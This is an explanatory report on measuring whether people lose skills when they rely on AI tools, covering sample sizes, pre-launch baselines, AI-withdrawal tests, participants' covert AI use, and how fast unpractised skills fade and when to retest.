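For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a doctor found an adenoma, the number of cases needed in each period is

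m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two periods. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give this as part of a longer formula. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that the assessor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

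For a change from 30% to 35%, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,370 cases in each period. A fall from 35% to 30% needs the same number, and one from 30% to 25% needs about 1,250. The change is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

Many medical trials are far smaller because they are designed to detect larger effects. *Automatic Quality Control System and Adenoma Detection Rates During Routine Colonoscopy* planned for 501 patients per group to detect a rise of 8 percentage points from 24%. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* planned for 120 per group to detect a difference of 17 percentage points. With 120 cases in each period, a clinic would have only about a 13% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%.

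The formula assumes that cases are independent, but a few workers usually handle many cases each, and one worker's cases resemble each other. The intracluster correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of total variation that comes from differences between workers. To correct for it, Rutterford and colleagues multiply the number of cases by 1 + (n − 1) × ICC, where n is the number of cases per worker.

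*Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists' proximal serrated polyp detection rate* reports a trial designed to distinguish between detection rates of 10% and 12.5% for another kind of growth. The basic formula gives about 2,500 examinations per group. With 100 examinations per doctor and an assumed ICC of 0.005, the multiplier is 1.495, which raises the requirement to about 3,740 examinations, or 38 doctors, per group. The trial's planners also got 38, using specialist software.

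An ICC of 0.005 may be too low for adenoma detection. In *High quality colonoscopy*, the middle half of 48 doctors had detection rates between 28.8% and 38.1%, which implies an ICC of very roughly 0.01. The wider spread among the 107 doctors mentioned earlier implies about 0.03. The next table shows how many cases are needed in each period if every worker contributes 50.

| Change to detect | Independent cases | ICC 0.01 | ICC 0.03 |
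|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 350 | 530 | 870 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 2,050 | 3,390 |
| 30% to 33% | 3,760 | 5,600 | 9,290 |
| 30% to 32% | 8,390 | 12,500 | 20,720 |

Recording more cases from the same few workers eventually stops making the baseline more precise. If the ICC is 0.03 and different people work in the two periods, a firm needs at least 42 workers in each period to detect a change from 30% to 35%, however many cases each worker handles.

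Following the same workers through both periods reduces the number of cases needed, because stable differences between workers cancel out. If their underlying rates in the two periods correlate at 0.8, the number needed falls from the 3,390 in the table to about 1,740. Small teams gain even more from a test with a continuous score. The invented firm in the first section, whose accountants declined by 0.4 SD, would have needed about 98 people at each date to detect the decline if different people took each test. If the same people took both tests and their two scores correlated at 0.8, about 22 would be enough, although practice might improve their second scores.

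Effects in everyday use may be smaller than in experiments. Fan recommends that studies of students plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD and estimates that such studies would need thousands of participants.

### Testing more than once before launch

The Polish doctors' baseline covered a single three-month period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the later fall could therefore also be due to the season, a change in patients or an existing trend.

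Several tests before launch would help to separate the AI's effect from a trend that had already begun. Suppose the share of a firm's staff who pass a quarterly test falls from 84% to 82%, 80% and then 78% just before launch, and is 74% two quarters after launch. The pass rate has fallen 4 points since the last test before launch, but it was already falling 2 points a quarter, so the AI has made no visible difference. If the pass rate had instead risen from 72% to 78% over the same four tests and was still 78% two quarters after launch, a comparison with the last test alone would suggest no change, although the pass rate would be 4 points below its earlier trend.

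Two measurements always fit a straight line perfectly, so an assessor needs at least three to see whether the trend is steady, and measurements covering at least a full year if the work is seasonal. Projecting the trend forward makes the comparison less precise. With four quarterly tests ending just before launch, the variance of the projected rate two quarters after launch is about 11 times that of a plain average of the same cases, and with 12 quarters it is about 6 times. Registries that already go back several years are therefore especially useful. A long record can also reveal a decline that began before launch because the organisation cut back training in anticipation of the AI.

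### Storing the test so that others can repeat it

The team that repeats the test in five years may never meet the people who designed it, so it will need the items, marking rules, instructions, time limits and samples of marked work. The original answers matter more than the scores, because a later team can mark the answers again.

Each person also needs a permanent code. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long tasks take people and AI systems, collected 733 attempts at problems under 31 participation records. Its two data sources did not share an identifier, so the researchers could not tell how many people those records represented. A firm with this problem could not match people's later scores to their earlier ones, and would lose the large saving from testing the same people twice.

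Test items should stay private. Burnell and colleagues recommend this because published items may have been in an AI system's training data, but people can also look up published answers or ask an AI for them. Leaving some items out of the first test and saving them for later use also helps. The record should show the date each worker first had access to the AI and which version it was. UK regulations require hospitals to list the version and year of installation for much of their imaging software, but the year alone is not precise enough to show whether a quarterly test took place before or after launch.

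### When the AI is already in use

Most readers will have missed the chance to record a baseline before the AI system arrived. They can still reconstruct part of it from imperfect substitutes, and several of these together are more convincing than one.

Archived work, such as old reports, essays or program code, can show how good people's work was before the AI. It seldom shows how long the work took or how much colleagues helped, and organisations may have kept only the better examples. It also has to be compared with new work that people do unaided in similar conditions. In the data-science test described earlier, for example, the conditions differed, because applicants had several days while the study's participants had 30 minutes and an AI. The archive should include only work from before staff could have used AI, because software that claims to detect AI-written text is too unreliable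 to remove such work afterwards.

Old exam items, given again under the original conditions, are the best substitute for a missing baseline of knowledge and well-defined skills. They work poorly if the items have leaked or the syllabus has changed. They also need the original stakes, since people try harder when a result counts. Fan saw how much conditions matter in data on 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap could not be attributed to AI.

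Sites that have not yet adopted the system can be used to estimate what staff at adopting sites would be able to do now if they had never used it, but not what those staff could do before it arrived. These sites may be smaller or poorer, or have different patients, and their staff may already use general chatbots on their own. An assessor should ask about this and look for older figures that allow the two groups of sites to be compared.

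People who choose not to use AI are a weaker comparison, because they may differ from users in ability or motivation. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles unaided, then with AI available, then unaided again. In the last phase, participants who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. That gap alone could mean that AI held people back or that weaker solvers asked for help. The researchers could investigate this because they had measured everyone's unaided performance in the first phase. Someone comparing users with non-users today has no such earlier measurement.

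Surveys from before 2023 are useful for broad skills such as literacy and numeracy, but rarely cover a specific occupation's tasks. The O*NET data that Cantarella and colleagues used are old enough to serve as a baseline but do not come from tests of workers. Online platforms that test their users may hold better records. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, where nobody had to plan a baseline because the platform already recorded scores. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised retention tests but rose on unsupervised ones.

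More recent data labelled "human baseline" need checking, because they cannot show unaided capability if participants were allowed to use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, collected answers from 420 people who could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

A test given today is still useful as a baseline for any further decline and for the next AI system. Institutions can also record baselines for new staff. According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, some institutions require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. Scoring those cases would give the institution a baseline for each newcomer, although people who trained with AI may already be less capable than earlier recruits were.

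### Programmes that would record baselines

In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, 78% said it is important to monitor performance over the long term after AI arrives. *Skill Rot and Skill Augmentation* (Liu, 2026) makes a similar case for the testing organisation ETS but does not describe a monitoring programme.

Researchers have proposed more detailed plans. Fan proposes testing students before they use AI in a course, then, with their consent, linking records of their AI use to later unaided tests of what they remember and can apply to new problems. Greengrass's plan would do something similar for doctors. Burnell and colleagues want to test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on a wide range of mental tasks. They aim to judge AI systems, but researchers could later use stored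 results to measure how people's abilities had changed. However, participants would have the same tools as the AI systems, so the results would describe unaided capability only on tasks without such tools.

The longest programme is *The AI Century Study*, in which the American Institutes for Research (AIR) plans to follow children and their families across the United States for 100 years. It will use surveys, interviews and records of education, work and health, and will observe people's use of AI without trying to change it. The children are growing up with AI, so they will have no pre-AI baseline. Most of their parents finished school before chatbots existed, so the parents' school records, if the study obtains them, could supply part of the missing baseline.

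## How to test people without the AI

A baseline reveals a decline only if it is followed by a withdrawal test, which tests the same people without the AI. The tester has to choose how to remove the AI, and that choice affects the score.

### Four ways to take the AI away

| Kind of test | What happens | What the score reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden removal | The AI disappears during the work, without warning | How people would cope with a failure, including their surprise and their willingness to carry on | Does not isolate skill; dangerous in live work |
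| Announced AI-free session | People know the date and work or sit an exam without the AI | Something close to their best unaided work | People may revise for it |
| Random AI-free tasks | A random draw decides, task by task, whether a person may use the AI | The gap between aided and unaided work at one date | People avoid the AI-free tasks; shows no decline without a baseline |
| Outage | The AI fails by accident, and work records show how people managed | Unaided work on real cases, by people who don't know that anyone is measuring | Outages are rare and short, and the cases may be untypical |

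Where suddenly removing the AI would put lives at risk, people can be tested in a simulator, as pilots are. A clinic that has its AI only on some days resembles a test with randomly assigned AI-free tasks, but only if the days are chosen at random.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced open-source programmers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. When METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, ten of the same programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. AI tools had improved in the meantime, but the estimate would also have shifted this way if the programmers had become slower without AI. A researcher looking for a decline would have to compare their AI-free times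 at the two dates, on tasks of similar difficulty.

### What a drop on removal can mean

People may do worse after an AI is taken away because they have lost skill, but there are at least three other explanations. They may try less hard, because work that took seconds now takes minutes. The removal may surprise them and break their concentration. Or they may be unused to the new screen, as someone would be after years of reading scans with the suspicious areas already marked.

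An assessor with enough test takers can separate these explanations by varying the test conditions. Suppose an insurer's 400 claims handlers averaged 80 points on an unaided test before the insurer adopted an AI system. Two years later, it randomly assigns them to four groups of 100 and gets these (invented) results.

| Conditions of the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI removed without warning | 66 |
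| A week's warning | 70 |
| A week's warning, and practice on the AI-free screen | 72 |
| A week's warning, practice, and a bonus for each correct answer | 77 |

The handlers who lost the AI without warning scored 14 points below the baseline. A warning added back about 4 of those points, practice on the screen 2 and a bonus 5, which leaves about 3 that could be lost skill. This division is rough, because a week's warning removes surprise but also allows revision, and practice on the screen may also revive some of the skill. The handlers' 77 is comparable with their baseline of 80 only if the baseline test offered the same bonus. If scores have an SD of 10 points, groups of 100 can reliably detect a difference of 4 points, but detecting 2 points would take about 390 people per group.

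The right figure depends on what the insurer wants to know. If it wants to know how staff would perform during an AI failure on a busy Monday, the answer is nearer 66, because surprise and low effort would affect their work that day too. If it is deciding whether to retrain them, 77 is a better guide.

Smaller organisations can look within a single test for signs that something other than lost skill is lowering scores. Handlers who skip questions, answer very quickly or fail items that are easy for almost everyone are probably not trying. Surprise should lower scores only on the first few items, whereas lost skill should lower them throughout. A comparison group can help show the effect of an unfamiliar screen, if its members also lose, at the same moment, something they had been using.

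### Ten minutes with GPT-5

Liu, Christian and colleagues used several of these safeguards in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), and their results changed when the safeguards were added. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from 3/5 + 1/4 up to calculations with three steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right result at once. The sidebar then disappeared, and the group did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 alone. Participants in the AI group knew that they would not have the AI for some problems, but not which ones. Everyone received $2.60 whatever their score, and anyone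 could skip a problem.

The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 73%, a gap of 0.42 SD. The AI group also skipped more problems.

The gap came partly from how Liu and colleagues chose whose results to count. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying GPT-5's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left most of the weakest people in the AI group but not in the control group.

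The second experiment, with 667 people, dealt with this by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had the AI and using the results to decide whom to exclude. Each group then lost about 12% of its members. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared when the AI did. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, or 0.19 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

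| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: AI group | Solved unaided: controls | Gap in SD (95% CI) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 0.42 (0.19 to 0.66) | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with pretest and matched sidebar | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.19 (0.03 to 0.36) | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.73) | 8% | 1% |

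The safeguards probably explain much of the shrinkage, but the confidence intervals of the two fraction experiments overlap, so some of it could be due to chance. The smaller figure is the one to quote for fractions because it comes from the experiment with the better design and the larger sample.

Skip rates help show how much of the gap comes from effort and how much from skill. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 9 percentage points more of the problems than the controls did and got about 7 points more of them wrong. In the second, each difference was about 3 points. So roughly half of each gap came from skipped problems. Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty. That is reasonable, but people also skip problems they cannot do, and someone who isn't trying may type in a careless answer. Offering half of each group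 a bonus for correct answers would have been a cleaner test.

Lack of practice probably accounts for some of the AI group's wrong answers. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared earlier in both fraction experiments. The controls had worked it out themselves a few minutes before, while many in the AI group had only asked the AI for the answer.

Liu and colleagues also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the AI. The 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls' 77%, and the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. The non-users had worked through the problems alone, almost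 exactly as the controls had, yet they beat the controls by 12 points, probably because people who turn down ready-made answers are more able or more motivated than average. The groups had similar pretest scores, but a pretest of three easy problems cannot reveal much about ability. Liu and colleagues themselves say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

The third experiment tested reading instead of fractions. Participants read two short texts that disagreed and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. After five such questions with GPT-5, the AI group answered three without it and got 76% right. The controls, who lost a sidebar of test-taking tips at the same point, got 89%. Using AI for five questions is unlikely to make adults noticeably worse readers, so lower effort is a more plausible explanation than lost skill. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions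 and the controls skipped 1%, where any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip.

None of the three experiments could have detected decay of an established skill, because ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. They measured how much practice the AI group had missed and how willing its members were to carry on alone. They also tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI, so they don't show whether the gap lasted until the next day. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and asking the AI again more attractive. If so, the effect could build up over months of daily use, but only a study lasting that long could show this.

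### Tests of learning

Short experiments are better suited to never-skilling, because people can fail to learn something in an hour. The largest of these so far took place in a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two chatbots, both built on GPT-4. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" had instructions, written with input from teachers, to give hints instead of solutions. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, teachers went over a topic the pupils had met before, and then each classroom was randomly assigned to practise it with GPT Base, with GPT Tutor or with no AI. The pupils then took a test on it. The researchers did this for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice each time.

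Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the controls in practice but 17% worse on the tests, which they took without the chatbot. Pupils with GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, according to Fan's review, but the researchers could not detect any difference between their test scores and the controls'. GPT Tutor therefore seems to have avoided most of the harm.

Since both chatbots used the same model, the experiment shows that "with AI" is too vague a label for a withdrawal test. An organisation that tests staff after two years with one configuration of a tool learns little about other configurations, so it needs to record the tool's version and configuration, and how people used it. Fan distinguishes a tool's configuration from the share of the thinking that the user does, since one pupil can click through hints without reading them and another can carefully check a ready-made answer.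 Researchers have randomised the configuration in a few trials, but they did not randomise what users did in any of the trials that Fan reviewed.

The Anthropic trial of software engineers described earlier tested adults in a similar way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited people who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a short warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-mark quiz without AI. They had to find errors in code, explain what code did and answer questions about Trio's concepts.

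The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is nearer 15 percentage points than 17. With 26 people in each group, the confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain.

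Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how the AI group had worked. Four people who had the assistant write all the code were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. These groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the AI, so the pattern is a hypothesis to test, like the split between answer-seekers and hint-seekers in the fraction experiment. People may learn from their own mistakes. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user into one, which fits the AI group's particular weakness on questions about finding errors.

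Shen and Tamkin went through five versions of their quiz, and the problems they found could affect any withdrawal test. In one pilot, participants scrolled between questions and worked out answers from code shown elsewhere in the quiz, so the researchers split it across several pages. In another, only 60% of those without AI finished the tasks in time, because they struggled with general Python syntax unrelated to Trio. The researchers added syntax hints for everyone, because otherwise the study would have measured how well people remembered syntax.

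### Gains that outlast the aid

Some people do better on a withdrawal test than they would have if they had never used AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it in supervised sessions, with or without generative AI. The students then took unaided tests immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 SD higher on the first knowledge test, and the gain persisted a week later. Their essays were little better while they had the AI, but the essays they wrote alone a week later had better style and relevance, an improvement that testing only on the first day would have missed.

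According to Fan, the trial had 211 participants, and the gains went mainly to students who used the AI to explain concepts. Those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI. This comparison is also not randomised, but it resembles what Shen and Tamkin saw among the engineers. The instructions may also help explain why the two trials point in opposite directions overall. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish the task as fast as possible, which encourages delegation, while the students in Contractor and Reyes's trial were there to learn about a topic.

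The best-known evidence of gains at work comes from software failures. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a business software company, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. To find out whether these agents had learned anything, the economists looked at outages of the assistant, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

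During outages, agents who had been using the assistant finished chats 15–25% faster than they had before they got it. Agents whose assistant failed a month after they got it were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were. Agents who had followed many of its suggestions from the start improved, while those who usually ignored them were no faster during outages, however long they had had the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues take this as a sign that agents learned by trying the suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted.

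The outage results are evidence from several months of real work against the assumption that reliance always erodes skill. Outages were rare, though, so the estimates are noisy. Agents apparently gained more during outages than when the assistant was working normally, when chats were only 10–15% shorter than before. This suggests that outage chats were different, perhaps simpler, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge is possible. Duration was also the only outcome they could measure chat by chat, and a shorter chat is not necessarily a better one, since an agent who had forgotten how to solve difficult problems might also end chats quickly.

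An organisation with the right records can improve on this design. Some agents lost their suggestions during an outage while colleagues who had logged in earlier, or used a different server, kept them. Comparing the two groups over the same hours would largely remove differences between the customers each group served. The organisation would also need to record whether each case was solved and whether the customer came back with the same problem.

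### Covert AI use and refusals

A withdrawal test fails if participants keep using the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, which recruited 39 people through an online platform, 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, for the tasks or the quiz. They gave stricter warnings in a second pilot with 107 people, and about 25% still used it. They solved the problem only by moving to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

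Cheating on this scale can distort a result in either direction. If a quarter of the controls use AI for the tasks and learn as little as the AI group, a true gap of 17 points on a later quiz would be measured as about 13. If they also use AI to answer the quiz, their scores go up and the gap may look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other AI tools but relied on their honesty, so either error could have affected their figures.

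Supervision can change a study's conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% in unsupervised placement tests but did not change in supervised tests.

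On supervised retention questions, which check whether students still know something they learned earlier, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%. If 70% of students would once have got a word problem right, an 85% rise in the odds takes that share to 81%, and a 25% fall takes it to 64%. A college with only unsupervised tests would have reported a clear improvement in a period when its students were probably learning less. The unsupervised rise is hard to explain without AI, but the supervised result is not very precise, since it rests on 6,698 answers and its confidence interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall.

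In-person supervision is the safest option, followed by screen recording, though a recording does not show a phone next to the keyboard. The organisation has to use the same method for the test as for the baseline, because people may try harder, or become nervous, when someone is watching.

Some people refuse to work without AI, which is harder to prevent. METR's second experiment paid programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing, about half of them without AI. More programmers declined to take part than in the first experiment because they did not want to give up AI for half their work. The lower pay also put people off, since METR had offered $150 an hour the first time. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some left AI-free tasks unfinished, and one finished none of them.

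These gaps probably made METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up programming too low. They would also cause a study of decline to underestimate it, because the people and tasks that depend most on AI go missing. An employer can reduce the problem by drawing AI-free tasks from the normal queue of work, so that nobody chooses which tasks to submit, and by counting unfinished tasks as results. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that everyone has to do. Whoever runs the test should also report how many people refused and, if records exist, how those people did on earlier tests.

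### Why self-ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how skilled they are is easier than testing them, and their answers sometimes correctly show which group is more skilled. In the Trio trial, the engineers without AI rated their own learning higher than the AI group did, and they also scored higher on the quiz. Some AI users wrote afterwards that they had felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

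In the Turkish school, pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower on the test than the others but did not feel they had learned less, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, so a survey would have missed the problem. METR found that programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up could also be quite unreliable. People can also be too pessimistic. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians said they were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but nobody tested whether they had lost any.

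The survey of problem-solving mentioned earlier, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, shows how little a study can establish about capability without a withdrawal test. It surveyed students and staff of a German university campus three times over six months and included four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Participants could use ChatGPT, so their answers reflect aided performance. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, and some people joined or left along the way. A change between waves could therefore come from different people taking part, and there was no comparison group.

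Its most useful finding is that on the hardest problem, where 47.8% of answers were correct, participants' confidence in their solutions exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. Even this comparison is uncertain, because only people who had used ChatGPT on a problem rated their confidence, while the accuracy figure may include people who had not.

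## How often to retest, given how fast unpractised skills fade

A withdrawal test shows how well people work without the AI on the day they take it. When to repeat it depends on how fast the skill is likely to fade. Most of the psychological evidence on this comes from people who learned something and then stopped doing it altogether. People who work with an AI usually still do part of the task, so their skills may fade more slowly.

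### How fast a skill fades when nobody uses it

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first forgetting curve in 1885, after testing himself. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later measured how much less time he needed to relearn them. Relearning took about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month, so most of the loss came on the first day.

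Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, looked for a similar curve in skills that matter at work. They pooled 178 results comparing performance at the end of training with performance after a period without practice.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average loss (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Under a day | 3 | None |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
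| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| Over a year | 3 | 1.27 |

People in these studies seem to lose more skill after two weeks without practice than after three months, probably because studies with different gaps used different tasks. Arthur and colleagues hoped to fit a curve to the results, but judged the data too uneven because half the results came from gaps of a week or less.

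Their abstract gives the loss after a year as 1.4 SD, but their results table gives 1.27. They also misread the statistic when they write that the average participant was then "performing at less than 92% of their performance level". A loss of 1.4 SD means that about 92% of people fresh from training would outperform the average person a year later.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, collected 1,352 results from 457 sources, all on skills that involve movement, such as inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. Tatel fitted straight lines to the results, on which skill loss grew by 0.08 SD a month in studies that scored accuracy and by 0.06 SD in those that scored speed or a mixture of the two. The table shows the losses on these lines and the share of the original training gain people would keep.

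| Time without regular use | Accuracy | Speed | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.48 SD (68% kept) | 0.33 SD (83% kept) | 0.77 SD (69% kept) |
| 6 months | 0.72 SD (52% kept) | 0.52 SD (72% kept) | 0.96 SD (61% kept) |
| 12 months | 1.18 SD (20% kept) | 0.90 SD (52% kept) | 1.33 SD (46% kept) |
| 24 months | 2.12 SD (none kept) | 1.66 SD (12% kept) | 2.07 SD (16% kept) |

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version by Tatel and the psychologist Phillip Ackerman, estimates that without practice people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for a mixture of the two.

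These are the best general figures available, but they are rough. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main data, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Time without use explained between 5% and 15% of the variation in losses, so the task and the study mattered far more. The straight line also cannot hold for long, because after about 16 months it predicts that people will be less accurate than they were before training. The curves Tatel tried fitted speed and the mixture no better than a line did. One curve fitted accuracy better, but it did not fall steadily, so Tatel rejected it as implausible.

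### What slows the loss

Practising beyond first success, which psychologists call overlearning, probably helps people retain a skill. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis in which overlearning improved retention by 0.63 SD. Arthur and colleagues found almost no effect, but they had data on the amount of overlearning for only 30 of their 178 results. Tatel suspects that the benefit comes from practising until a skill becomes automatic, which few people achieve in training. If so, veterans who did a task for years before the AI arrived should lose the skill more slowly than recent trainees, and an organisation should retest the trainees sooner.

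Skill loss also depends on the kind of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 SD on physical tasks and 1.15 SD on mental ones. AI mostly takes over mental work, which Tatel left out, so Tatel's rates may understate how fast those skills fade. However, accuracy fell about 0.11 SD a month more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and people retained tasks with more steps better than simple ones. Real-world tasks also tend to have more steps, so Tatel could not tell which feature slows the decline.

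Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.94 SD when the later test matched the conditions of training and 2.07 SD when it did not. Only four results came from tests under changed conditions, so the 2.07 figure could be far off. Removing an AI also changes the conditions, which is another reason to let people get used to the AI-free screen before testing them.

Occasional practice during the gap slowed the loss of accuracy by about 0.06 SD a month. Tatel counted an earlier test as practice, so people who are retested may keep their skills better than their untested colleagues. Tatel's remedy is to use three groups, one that takes only the early test, one that takes only the late test, and one that takes both. If the people who took both do better on the late test than those who took only that one, the difference is the effect of testing. An organisation that finds such an effect can also use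 the tests as low-cost refresher training.

### Relearning savings

A low score after a long break can exaggerate the damage, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The psychologist Edgar Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Savings are the share of the original practice that a person no longer needs:

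savings = (practice needed the first time − practice needed the second time) / practice needed the first time.

If 11 days were enough to bring Swift back to the old standard, the savings were (50 − 11) / 50, or 78%.

To measure savings, an organisation needs a record of how many practice cases each person originally took to reach the standard. At the retest, it scores the first few cases separately, without feedback, and then gives feedback until the person reaches the standard again. Someone who once needed 40 cases and now needs 10 has savings of 75%. If no record exists, the organisation can use the number of cases today's newcomers need instead. Comparing with newcomers is useful even when a record exists, because better teaching materials would also make relearning look fast.

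Savings can also distinguish skill decay from never-skilling. Two employees may both score 50 on an unaided test, one because the skill has faded and the other because it never formed. With practice, the first should improve quickly and the second at a newcomer's pace.

Relearning during the test itself can hide a decline. In Tatel's example, a golfer misses the first putt by more than two feet and then lands the remaining nine within six inches of the hole, so the average looks good although the first putt was poor. For someone who has to resuscitate a patient, the first minute may be all that counts. An accounting department with a month's notice before its software disappears can rely more on relearning its old skills quickly.

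In 378 of Tatel's 1,352 results, people did better after the break than before it, and in 122 of those cases the break lasted more than a week. They may have relearned the skill during the test, or traded accuracy for speed or the reverse. In 16 of the 122 cases, a gain in speed or accuracy came with a loss in the other. A retest should therefore record both time and errors, and repeat the original instructions about which matters more.

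### From a rate of decay to a date for the next test

The simplest model of decay assumes that people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill in every week:

s(t) = s(0) · exp(−βt),

where s(0) is the score at the start, t is time and β is the rate of decay. The half-life is the time at which s(t) is half of s(0). At that point exp(−βt) = 1/2, so t = ln 2 / β, or about 0.693 / β. With β = 0.02 per week, the half-life is about 35 weeks.

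To set a retest date, the assessor chooses the smallest change of interest, which is the smallest fall that would lead the organisation to do something. If that is a fraction f of the starting score, then 1 − f = exp(−βt), and the time until people reach it is

t = −ln(1 − f) / β.

The next table uses the half-lives for accuracy and speed given above, and an invented half-life of five years for people who still practise often.

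| Smallest change of interest | Half-life 6.5 months | Half-life 13 months | Half-life 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 weeks | 1 month | 4 months |
| 10% | 1 month | 2 months | 9 months |
| 20% | 2 months | 4 months | 19 months |

The score needs a meaningful zero for "20%" to make sense. For the two half-lives from the retention studies, zero is the level before training.

These dates also depend on the shape of the curve. Tatel's straight line for accuracy starts with an immediate drop of 0.25 SD, so on that line people lose a fifth of their training gain in under three weeks instead of two months. An organisation that knows little about how fast its people's skills fade should therefore make the first gap between tests short and lengthen later ones if scores hold up.

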